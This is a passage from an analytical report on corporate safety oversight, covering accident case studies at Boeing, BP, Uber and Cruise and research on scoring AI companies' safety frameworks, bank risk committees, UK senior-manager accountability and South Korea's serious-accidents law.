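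Some of the reorganisation had not taken effect in practice. Some engineers who approve designs on the FAA's behalf had new supervisors but rarely dealt with them and still reported to their old ones. Boeing's written procedures also described the old structure.

The panel did find improvements. Boeing had made it harder for managers to interfere with the staff who act for the FAA, and a programme in which trained employees taught their colleagues safety management was working well. Some interviewees said Boeing's legal department had briefed them beforehand. This may have made them more guarded, although they still criticised the company a good deal.

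### The missing bolts

On 5 January 2024, while the panel was finishing its work, a Boeing 737-9 lost a door plug, the section of fuselage that fills an unused exit, about six minutes after leaving Portland, Oregon. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*, seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

In October 2023, Boeing delivered an aircraft to Alaska Airlines with a door plug that workers had removed during a repair and put back without its four bolts. Nobody on a safety committee had decided to deliver it in that condition. WBHM's *NTSB faults Boeing for lack of safety protocols* reported that Boeing had no record of who did the work. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said the company had relied on "a single point of failure", a person who did not file a record.

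The decisions senior leaders did make were more general. They chose to run the new safety system alongside the old one, and the directors decided how much safety counted towards executives' pay. The expert panel calculated that product safety made up about 4% of the annual bonus for 2022. Boeing's long-term awards also required executives to complete training on the safety management system, but that requirement did not cover what they did afterwards.

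NTSB investigators concluded in *Boeing’s Inadequate ‘Training, Guidance and Oversight’ Led to Mid-Exit Door Plug Blowout* that Boeing's safety management system was inadequate in the two years before the accident and had not identified and reduced risks before they caused harm. They also found that the FAA had failed to make Boeing fix "repetitive and systemic" problems with how it removed parts.

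The FAA had judged the same system to be operating as intended only six months before those two years began. The system may have deteriorated quickly, but it seems more likely that the FAA had checked whether the system had the right parts and procedures without establishing whether it found real hazards. The system was voluntary, and the NTSB noted that it had no formal FAA oversight.

Boeing had the information it needed. At the NTSB's hearing in June 2025, Homendy said that internal audits, employees' reports and quality alerts had all revealed the problems, according to California Insider's *Boeing, FAA Share Blame for Door Panel Flying Off*. A senior committee can ask why audits in several factories keep finding that workers remove parts without recording it, but only if someone combines the separate reports and shows the committee the pattern.

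Boeing replaced much of its management after the accident, and Kelly Ortberg became chief executive in summer 2024. A year later, Homendy said Ortberg had made many safety improvements but needed to do more (OPB, 2025). The FAA accepted all 53 of the expert panel's recommendations in *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024) and said it was tracking each one. The NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* nonetheless recommended that the FAA convene another independent panel on Boeing's safety culture.

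At the end of 2026, Boeing is still moving from its voluntary system to the one that federal law requires it to have working by May 2027. It is therefore too early to know whether compulsory oversight will reveal problems that were missed under the voluntary system.

### BP before Deepwater Horizon

BP, the British oil company, had also reorganised its oversight of safety after a disaster. In March 2005 an explosion at its refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents, recommended that BP appoint an independent director with professional experience of refineries and preventing major accidents in them.

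BP instead hired an outside expert to advise the directors for five years and gave their safety committee a larger role. It also created a Group Operational Risk Committee. A footnote in the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016) describes this committee as sitting "at the highest level within the company" to help understand and manage risk, but does not name its chair or list the risks it reviewed. BP's case is therefore good evidence of what can go wrong beneath a top-level risk committee, but not of how a chief executive behaves as chair.

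On 20 April 2010, oil and gas burst from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing eleven people. BP had hired the rig from Transocean.

Most of the safety data that BP's leaders received was about personal safety rather than process safety. Personal safety concerns common injuries that usually affect one person, such as falls, while process safety concerns rare failures that release dangerous materials or energy and can kill many people at once. A company can prevent falls without making an explosion any less likely, so a drop in the injury rate is little evidence about the risk of a disaster.

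In 2004, BP's chief executive praised the Texas City refinery for its "best year ever" on safety because it had recorded few worker injuries. Audits that year had identified serious process safety problems, and an explosion occurred at the refinery the following March.

After Texas City, BP created a quarterly report called the Orange Book for senior executives and directors. The Chemical Safety Board found that its figures did not show whether the company's main safeguards against major accidents were working. The report also set no targets, so directors might not know whether a figure was good.

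The regional data for the Gulf of Mexico had the same weakness. The 2009 figures covered injuries, spills and gas releases, all of which had already happened. BP had also planned to track overdue inspections and completed assessments of major accident risks, which might have warned of trouble, but it reported no numbers for either. The data did not include well kicks, which are surges of oil, gas or water into a well and can be early signs of a blowout.

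BP told shareholders in its 2009 annual report that its recordable injury rate had fallen by 20% in a year. Executives were touring the Deepwater Horizon to celebrate its excellent injury record when the well blew out.

At least one leader had noticed that the measures were poor. Several months before the blowout, Transocean's president, Steven Newman, wrote to senior managers that their supposed warning indicators had "nothing to do with actually preventing accidents". He suggested asking rig managers how many tasks had gone ahead without a planning discussion, then asking how they knew. This would have been a rough measure, but it would have made managers go out on deck and look. In July 2009, a couple of months before Newman wrote, Transocean's own review of the rig had measured health and safety only by injury figures.

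Meanwhile, BP's senior managers were cutting costs. The vice-president in charge of drilling in the Gulf had personal targets for reducing costs but none for process safety, and the division cut its 2009 operating budget by about 10%. After Texas City, BP had designed a better way to manage major risks but was still introducing it. The Chemical Safety Board found that BP had not applied its own major accident risk process at Macondo.

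The investigators concluded that neither BP nor Transocean had a culture that promoted process safety, and that their directors were not engaged enough in process safety. Five years after Texas City, BP still had no independent director with a background in refineries and process safety. No independent member of the directors' safety committee had professional experience in offshore drilling. These directors depended on BP employees to identify the gaps in the company's data.

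BP's next chief executive, Bob Dudley, created a safety and operational risk division that reported directly to him and independently oversaw operating decisions, according to ABC13's *Commission releases key findings of BP oil spill investigation*. BP also began to tell shareholders more about major hazards. Transocean, which was slower to learn, paid executives bonuses for its "best year in safety performance" in 2010, the year its rig sank, because the bonus formula counted injuries and dropped objects. Safety made up 20% of that formula, five times Boeing's share in 2022, but a larger share does little good when the formula measures the wrong thing.

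### Uber's test programme

Uber had much less structure for managing safety than Boeing or BP. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of its self-driving test cars hit and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to The Verge (2019), an NTSB investigator said that Uber's self-driving unit had no safety plan at the time, and no document setting out who was responsible for managing safety. The unit also had no safety division or dedicated safety manager.

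The findings are more about this missing structure than about what Uber's executives knew. Without a safety manager, nobody had the specific job of assessing the test programme's risks and reporting them to senior leaders. If an executive had asked about safety, the answer would have come from people whose main job was to get the cars working.

Uber's decision before the crash to reduce the number of people in each test car from two to one was particularly important, because a second person could have watched the road if the first did not. The remaining operator in Tempe was looking at a mobile phone. The car's system had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the collision, according to ETSC's *“Inadequate safety culture” contributed to fatal Uber automated test vehicle crash*, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

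A safety management system would normally have required someone to assess the change from two operators to one. They might still have approved it, but they would have had to consider automation complacency, a well-known problem in which people stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the car. It also found contributing failures at Uber, including inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and no adequate way to deal with their complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It cited Arizona's weak oversight of testing as a further factor, along with the pedestrian, who had drugs in her blood and was crossing outside a crosswalk. This account is more useful than blaming the operator alone, since another tired or bored person in the same seat might have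 done the same.

In August 2020 Uber promised to publish more safety information about its self-driving cars (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). A few months later it agreed to sell its self-driving unit to Aurora.

### What Cruise's leaders knew

Cruise ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors (GM) owned about 80% of Cruise but had largely let it run independently. Cruise had a safety management system and a written plan for serious incidents, which set out what its crisis management and senior leadership teams should do.

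On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet beneath it.

Cruise and GM hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to investigate what Cruise told officials afterwards. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors. Their report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, reconstructs the night in detail.

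| Time | What people at Cruise knew | What Cruise did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 October, 9:29 pm | The collision happens | Sends support staff to the scene |
| Later that evening | A contractor at the scene sees blood two to three car lengths from where the vehicle stopped | Tells the contractor to bring in the phone with the photographs instead of posting them to the usual channel |
| 3 October, 12:15 am | Leaders have a 14-second video that ends before the dragging | The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, chooses what to show the media |
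| 12:53 am | Leaders are unaware of the dragging | Publishes a statement that does not mention it |
| 3:45 am | An engineering director posts that the vehicle moved on with the pedestrian beneath it | Other staff discuss the message |
| 6:28 am | Staff receive a link to a 45-second video that shows the dragging | Senior leaders meet at 6:45 am |
| Later on 3 October | Leaders and more than 100 employees know about the dragging | Briefs officials without mentioning it in several meetings |

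An engineer's discovery at Cruise reached the leadership within about three hours, in the middle of the night, so managers did not filter out the bad news.

Cruise's leaders focused too much on the press. Early news reports had wrongly blamed the company for the first impact, and executives felt "under siege". The online meeting meant to establish what had happened became almost entirely about correcting the press. Vogt insisted on approving any video or statement for the media. One interviewee said Cruise had abandoned its incident plan because it involved too much manual work.

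Cruise's approach was to play officials the full video and let it "speak for itself". In three of the briefings on 3 October, a poor internet connection probably stopped officials from seeing it clearly, and Cruise's staff did not say that the vehicle had dragged the pedestrian. Staff did discuss the dragging fully with San Francisco's police, fire and transport agencies, and the federal road safety regulator received a copy of the video within hours.

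Cruise also kept giving journalists the version of events that ended before the dragging. Its leaders thought they owed the media less disclosure than they owed regulators. That may be true in law, but the public gets information from the press, and people in San Francisco were sharing their streets with the vehicles.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators. It found no evidence that Cruise had set out to mislead regulators, but that conclusion warrants caution because Cruise and GM were the law firm's clients, its lawyers interviewed no regulators, and they could not establish for certain which video Cruise had shown the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. In November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and it agreed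 to pay a $500,000 fine.

California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, three weeks after the collision. Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive and other senior executives resigned, according to OPB's *GM’s driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). CBT News reported that the co-founders and nine other leaders left, and that Cruise laid off 24% of its workforce. GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024.

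### What the cases have in common

Leaders in these companies paid attention to whatever they measured or feared most, which was injury rates and costs at BP and headlines at Cruise. Both groups were working hard on what they called safety or accuracy, which may have made it harder for them to notice what they were neglecting. A chief executive who chairs a safety review board will have the same difficulty if the agenda contains only figures the company already collects.

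Boeing and BP also found it easier to reorganise than to change how people worked. Each company responded to a disaster with new committees and reporting lines, then had another serious accident within about five years. At Boeing, some engineers had never really moved to their new supervisors. At Texas City, federal inspectors returned in 2009 and found 439 violations they classed as wilful, although BP had told shareholders about extensive improvements.

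The failures happened at different points, though, and they need different remedies. Boeing needed to connect its reports and show senior executives the pattern. BP needed measures of the right danger and directors who could recognise when the measures were wrong. Uber needed somebody whose job was to assess risk. Better reporting would not have helped Cruise much, because its leaders knew the central fact before they briefed the regulators. They needed someone with enough authority to insist that they disclose it.

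Owners and directors had the power to intervene in three of the cases, but that was not enough. Boeing's and BP's directors had safety committees, and GM could have overruled Cruise's managers at any time. A parent company that lets its subsidiary run itself probably won't learn about a bad decision much sooner than the public does.

Regulators had very different effects. Arizona barely supervised Uber's tests, and the FAA attended Boeing's weekly reviews but didn't get the company to fix its repeated problems with removed parts. California's Department of Motor Vehicles took Cruise's vehicles off the road with one order. It could do this because Cruise needed its permit, and because stopping a fleet of taxis is much less disruptive than stopping Boeing's production of airliners. The department acted only after a woman was seriously injured.

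### What an accident investigation cannot prove

Investigators study failures far more often than successes, which can make a useful safeguard look useless. In a hypothetical group of 100 companies, 80 have a senior safety committee. Over ten years, a company without a committee has a 10% chance of a serious accident, and a committee halves this to 5%. On average, there would be four accidents at the 80 companies with committees and two at the other 20. Anyone who looked only at these six accidents would find a committee in two-thirds of them, and might wrongly conclude that committees do no good.

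The same problem affects the warnings that investigators find, which are easier to recognize once people know what happened. Investigators start with the missing bolts and work backwards to the audits that mentioned removed parts. Before the accident, Boeing's executives had to work through a large number of reports about many different problems, most of which never led to an accident. Even so, Homendy was probably right that the deficiencies "should have been evident", given how often they recurred.

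It is also hard to establish what would have happened with a better committee. The Chemical Safety Board called it "a legitimate question" whether a director with drilling experience could have provided better oversight of the risks at Macondo, but it did not claim that such a director would have prevented the blowout. An expert director might have asked for data on well kicks, received it, and still not known that this well was about to fail.

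Each inquiry also covered only the questions in its remit. Congress did not ask the Boeing panel to investigate particular accidents, so its findings about reporting and culture do not establish why the bolts were missing. Quinn Emanuel examined what Cruise told officials and left the safety of the company's vehicles to engineers. Its report is therefore not a basis for judging whether Cruise was right to remove its drivers.

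Investigations are much better than surveys of companies at tracing what happened to a particular warning. The Cruise report shows that an engineer sent a message at 3:45 am and who was meeting three hours later, which no survey could do. But there is no equivalent record of the accidents that committees prevented. If one of Boeing's weekly reviews had caught a dangerous fault in 2022 and the company had quietly fixed it, no investigator would have written a report about it.

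## Do these arrangements work, according to researchers?

Accident reports can't show whether senior safety committees usually help, but researchers have tried two other approaches. Some score AI companies' written policies on who decides, who advises and who checks. Others measure how companies behaved after a law made a committee or a named executive responsible for risk. A high score is not evidence that a company behaves well, because it can ignore its own policy.

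### Scores for what AI companies have written

In December 2025, SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, published *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Its researchers assessed the twelve companies that had published a safety framework, as they had promised to do at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The researchers read only the frameworks and marked each one on 65 criteria, which they adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company gets 0% on a criterion if its framework doesn't mention the subject, and 100% for an exemplary commitment. A statement that the company "may consider" something earns less than a firm promise.

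Governance makes up a quarter of the overall score. It has six parts, and the criteria within each part carry equal weight.

| Part of the governance score | Weight | What earns points |
|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 25% | Named risk owners, a management risk committee, rules for release decisions, procedures for incidents |
| Advice and challenge | 20% | A risk officer, an advisory committee, people who can challenge managers, risk tracking and reporting, a central risk team |
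| Audit | 20% | Internal auditors, external auditors |
| Oversight | 20% | A committee of the board of directors, another body outside the board |
| Culture | 10% | Commitment from leaders, training and drills, protection for staff who speak up |
| Transparency | 5% | Publishing the risks and the governance structure, sharing information with governments and other companies |

The scores were low:

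| Company | Overall | Governance | Management risk committee | Advisory committee | Board committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 0% | 10% | 25% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
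| xAI | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 0% | 25% | 90% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The median governance score was 20%. A company that copied the best of the twelve companies' commitments on each criterion would have scored 75%, much higher than the equivalent score for the technical parts of the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from banks and airlines, whereas some of the technical methods may not exist yet. If so, most of these companies could improve their governance by using existing practices.

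The study doesn't directly test aviation's model, because none of its criteria covers whether the chief executive chairs a committee or whether the person who decides controls the necessary money and staff. The closest criterion concerns who owns each risk. Microsoft scored 75% on it for giving authority to designated senior executives. OpenAI's framework gives final decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, but OpenAI scored only 10%, partly because the researchers couldn't tell how often the chief executive delegates. An aviation regulator might prefer OpenAI's arrangement because authority rests with one person unless it is delegated.

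### Why OpenAI got zero for a risk committee

The researchers gave OpenAI 0% for having a management risk committee, which is surprising because the study quotes the duties of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group at length. They explained the score with "No mention of a management risk committee." They counted the Safety Advisory Group elsewhere, giving OpenAI 90% for having a committee that advises management.

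Under the study's definition, a management risk committee should ideally make decisions about risk, and OpenAI's group only makes recommendations. But OpenAI seems to meet the definition's minimum, which is that the framework should refer to "executives making risk decisions in a structured manner". Its staff write reports, the group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a delegate decides. The researchers themselves gave OpenAI 75% for having clear rules on release decisions.

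Amazon's framework mentions no management committee, but the company still got 10% in that category because its senior leaders review safety plans before a launch. OpenAI's procedure is at least as structured, so a mark of 10% or 25% for OpenAI would have been more consistent.

G42, a technology company based in the United Arab Emirates, got the highest mark, 90%. Its Frontier AI Governance Board consists of the chief responsible AI officer, the head of responsible AI, the head of technology risk and the general counsel. The chief executive is not a member, which makes the board quite unlike the committee that aviation guidance recommends. In the passage the researchers quote, the board oversees work on advanced models and reviews risk assessments, but it is unclear whether it can approve or refuse a release. SaferAI disclosed that it helped to write G42's framework. This may not have affected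 the mark, but a scorer with no such connection would have been preferable.

The zero had little effect on OpenAI's total because this criterion is a quarter of the decision-making score, which is a quarter of the governance score. A mark of 25% would have raised OpenAI's governance score from 35% to about 37%. Even a mark of 90% would have raised it only to about 41%, and the overall score by little more than one point. The zero is too harsh, but the researchers were right that no committee of managers makes the release decision at OpenAI.

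Other scorers can reach very different totals. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21%, while another project, AI Lab Watch, gave it 5%, though both gave Google DeepMind 20%. AI Lab Watch also considers what companies do outside their frameworks. The SaferAI researchers acknowledge that they checked only whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. A company could earn a high mark for committing to external audits and then hire an incompetent auditor.

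### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, bases its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on broader evidence, including research papers, test results and companies' survey answers. For the July edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, and a panel of seven outside experts graded the companies.

For governance and accountability, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-, Meta a D+ and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Three of the four indicators behind these grades concern whistleblowing and the other concerns the company's structure and mandate, so a grade may reflect how a company treats employees who speak up more than who approves a release. The experts could weight the indicators as they wished, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so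 readers can't tell how much they disagreed.

The two sets of results differ most clearly on xAI. Stelling and colleagues gave it 58% for culture, the second-highest mark of the twelve, because its framework includes warnings about AI's dangers and a commitment to protect whistleblowers. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Both findings could be accurate, because Stelling and colleagues assessed xAI's written framework, while the Institute assessed the company itself.

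The institute recommends that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the Safety Advisory Group. This would prevent a chief executive from rejecting an inconvenient recommendation the week before a launch. But Britain's nuclear regulator insists that safety committees remain advisory, so that the operator can't pass responsibility to them. The change would also achieve little if the chief executive could still appoint the group's members. OpenAI could instead require the group's consent and send disagreements to the board's Safety and Security Committee, much as NASA sends disputes to more senior people on both sides.

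### What has changed since the scoring

Several of these scores describe arrangements that companies have since changed.

| Company | Changes that the 2025 SaferAI score leaves out | Changes since 3 June 2026, when the index's evidence ends |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Made its commitment to pause more conditional | Gave METR staff access similar to employees' |
| OpenAI | Its board committee gained a firmer power to halt releases | Reportedly dissolved its Preparedness team; admitted four outside evaluators |
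| Google DeepMind | Issued a new framework that still doesn't name the decision-maker | Google promised an independent board committee |
| Meta | Replaced its framework | Promised an independent board committee |
| xAI | None established | Promised an independent board committee |

The promises to set up board committees come from the White House accord of September 2026, which Anthropic and OpenAI also signed. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all scored 0% for such a committee in 2025, so keeping the promise would fill a gap.

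In 2025, all twelve companies scored 0% for committing to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference. By November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators publish independently, although both companies could still redact some information.

### Banks that had to appoint a risk committee

Bank regulation offers a fairly direct test of whether a new committee or officer changes a company's behaviour. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required publicly traded US banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a risk committee of directors. Those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer. Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, followed 94 banks from 2005 to 2015 to measure the effect of these requirements.

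The researchers compared banks that the law forced to make these appointments with banks that had already made them. If the appointments reduced risk, the first group should have become safer relative to the second. They measured risk by how much a bank's share price moved from day to day and how much it fell, on average, on its worst 5% of trading days. They also compared banks just above each size threshold with similar banks just below it.

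Risk committees had no significant effect on banks' risk, either near the size threshold or in the before-and-after comparison. Chief risk officers had no significant effect near the threshold, and the before-and-after comparison gave weak evidence that they increased risk. Banks became less risky after the law passed, but the committees and officers don't seem to be the reason. Banks also wrote more about risk, with the average annual report using the word 170 times in 2005 and 322 times in 2015.

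The study could miss a modest effect, because it covers only 94 banks and the law forced only some of them to change. The researchers counted any executive with "risk" in the job title as a chief risk officer, and couldn't establish whether that person was competent or reported directly to the chief executive. Share prices are also an imperfect measure, since they respond to much besides a bank's own decisions.

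Earlier work suggests that a post's powers matter more than its existence. Ellul and Yerramilli's 2013 study, which Balasubramanyan and colleagues discuss, scored the strength of banks' risk management on measures including directors' financial expertise and how often the committee met. Banks with strong, independent risk management took less risk. This may be because cautious banks choose stronger risk management, though the study tried to correct for that statistically. Ellul and Yerramilli also raised the possibility that many banks appointed risk managers "without giving them any real powers", which would make the two studies' results compatible.

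Appointing a chief safety officer could make colleagues less careful. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin found that banks used more derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attributed this to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to take chances elsewhere. Engineers might likewise take less care if they come to think of safety as someone else's job. Aviation's rule that the accountable executive keeps ultimate responsibility partly guards against this.

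Outside supervision may have more influence. Yilmaz (2023) studied US banks between 2015 and early 2020, before and after a 2018 law eased supervision of some large ones. The affected banks became riskier and posed more danger to the wider financial system, but their profits and market values rose and their compliance costs fell. The study covers different banks and years from the Dodd-Frank study, so the results don't allow a direct comparison of regulators and risk officers. But they show why a company might welcome lighter supervision even when it makes the company riskier.

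### Named managers in British finance

Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began in 2016, is closer to aviation's accountable executive because it makes named people answer for their areas of a financial company. *Is the Senior Managers and Certification Regime Changing Banking for Good?* (Hickman, 2022) describes it as a move from collective responsibility towards individual accountability, which had been lacking after the financial crisis. If a company breaks the rules, the regulator can ask whether the responsible manager took reasonable steps to prevent it.

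*The Senior Managers and Certification Regime in UK practice and global context*, by Hickman and Brener, is based on interviews with people who had helped to implement the regime or were subject to it. In a summary of the work, Hickman (2024) concludes that the regime has given senior managers a greater sense of responsibility. Its enforcement and its effects on culture and on keeping talented staff remain in dispute.

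Interviews can show how managers think about their jobs, which share prices cannot, but nobody can work out from them how much misconduct the regime prevented. The people interviewed also had reasons to give biased answers. Someone who spent years introducing the regime may want it to have worked, and a manager whose career it could end may exaggerate its faults.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which helps to run the regime, reviewed how banks apply it. Its *Senior Managers and Certification Regime Banking Stocktake Report* found that banks had set up processes to oversee staff in the certification part of the regime, under which companies vouch for the fitness of certain employees below the top level. The FCA also told senior managers to go beyond controls and processes and create an environment that minimises misconduct. The review is good evidence that banks complied with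 the procedures, but weaker evidence that their staff behaved better.

The government has since looked for ways to reduce the regime's burden. In *Reforming the Senior Managers Certification Regime* (2025), HM Treasury consulted on removing the certification part and changing how regulators approve senior managers in advance. Under the proposals, a named manager would still answer for each area.

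### Prosecuting executives in South Korea

South Korea went further with its *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), which lets courts punish business owners and responsible managing officers whose neglect of their safety duties causes deaths or injuries. When the law took effect in January 2022, it covered only enterprises with at least 50 employees and construction projects worth more than 5 billion won, so researchers could compare these with enterprises it didn't yet cover.

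Park, Woo and Lee made that comparison using national accident statistics for 2017 to 2023. They found no statistically significant national reduction in injuries or deaths, but rates of work-related disease fell significantly in construction (estimated coefficient -0.067).

The result for disease is uncertain. Many work-related diseases take years to develop, so a fall within two years may reflect changes in reporting or compensation claims. The researchers also examined several outcomes across several industries, which makes it more likely that at least one result looks significant by chance. The lack of an effect on deaths is also inconclusive, because two years is a short time for companies to change and for courts to hear cases. Trends at large and small enterprises may also have differed even without the law.

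Raw death counts are hard to interpret. According to Daum's *Fewer workers die at industrial sites*, deaths in accidents that the labour ministry investigated fell by 7.1%, from 644 in 2022 to 598 in 2023. The government did not credit the law for this fall. Kang (2022), in *Challengeable Legislation Against Fatal Occupational Accidents in Republic of Korea*, shows that the rate of fatal accidents had already fallen from 15.56 per 100,000 workers in 2000 to 4.31 in 2021. That is an average fall of about 6% a year, so the drop in 2023 might have happened without the law. Bizhankook, a Korean news site, linked a fall in construction deaths to the recession.

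Kang's figure of 828 deaths in 2021 comes from workers' compensation records, while the figure of 644 for 2022 covers deaths in accidents the ministry investigated. Most of the apparent 22% fall in the law's first year could therefore come from the change of method.

The law may also have affected companies' behavior in unhelpful ways. Asia Business Daily's *Busy Preparing 'Bulletproof Documents' for the Boss* reports complaints that companies concentrated on paperwork to prove their executives had met their duties. These complaints are anecdotal, but they are consistent with the worry that personal liability makes people protect themselves first.

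Game theory offers another reason for the modest results. In *Can the Serious Accidents Punishment Act Reduce Serious Accidents?*, Park and Hahn (2024) modeled how executives and workers respond to stricter liability. They found that making executives more responsible doesn't guarantee fewer accidents, because the result also depends on how much control executives have over workers. For example, a chief executive can buy safety harnesses but can't ensure that every worker uses one.

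### How far this applies to release decisions

The chief executive of an AI company can stop a launch with one instruction, whereas making a building site safer can require changing the habits of thousands of workers. If Park and Hahn are right about control, personal liability might therefore influence release decisions more than it influenced Korean workplaces. This is an inference from a model, though, and no experiment on product launches supports it.

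Accountability also works better when people know what precautions to take. Construction managers know that workers fall from roofs and that guard rails help. An executive who is about to release an AI model with a new ability may care a great deal about safety and still not know which test would reveal the danger. The threat of prison might lead the executive to pay for more tests, but the engineers might still not know what to look for.

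The incentive weakens further when harm takes years to appear. Suppose a model's harmful effects become clear four years after its release, and the executive who approved it left after two, having already received a bonus for launching on time. An aviation or AI law could keep that executive liable after leaving, but investigators would still have to reconstruct an old decision about a product that has changed many times.

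Findings about titles and powers in banks seem to apply to AI companies better than other findings from banks do. Banks and AI companies both make money by taking risks, and both can appoint someone to a safety post without giving that person the power to stop anything. The size of any effect found in banks doesn't apply to AI companies, because daily share price movements are a very different measure from a disaster that may never happen.

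Rare disasters are also hard to study statistically. Suppose, using invented figures, that a careless company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster at each release and a careful company has a 0.1% chance. After 20 releases, the careless company would still have an 82% chance of having caused no disasters, compared with 98% for the careful one. Researchers would need hundreds of releases to tell the two apart, and AI models change so quickly that the early releases might not be comparable with the later ones.

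Aviation's safety management systems present the same difficulty. The FAA justified requiring them with judgements about past accidents by people who knew how each one had happened, rather than by comparing accident rates at airlines with and without the system. That comparison would be hard to make because serious airline accidents are rare and most large airlines already had a senior safety committee.

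The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes US chief executives certify their companies' accounts, is a possible precedent for requiring their signature before each release. The effect of certification is hard to isolate because the Act applied to public companies across the market and also tightened auditing, which could itself explain any fall in accounting fraud. Accounts are also easier to check than forecasts of risk. An auditor can compare reported sales with invoices and bank records, but has nothing as definite to compare with a statement that a new model is acceptably safe.

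### The case for written commitments

Despite these results, the best argument for frameworks is that outsiders can hold a company to a promise only if they know what it promised. xAI, for instance, promised in its framework to share test results, then released Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. Stelling and colleagues could identify this as a broken commitment because xAI had written it down.

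Written commitments also let outsiders notice when a company weakens them. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal governance councils. Version 3.0 replaced their names with the phrase "appropriate governance function". In February 2025, xAI said it planned to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Internal practice may not have changed in either case, but the new wording gave outsiders a reason to ask whether it had.

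Auditors and courts can also use these documents. G42 commits to annual external audits of whether it follows its framework. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

The Korean reports of defensive paperwork suggest that companies may write to protect themselves once a document can be used against them. The usefulness of an audit also depends on the wording of the commitment it tests. An auditor can ask Anthropic for proof that both its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer approved a Risk Report, but Google DeepMind's framework names nobody whose approval an auditor could check.
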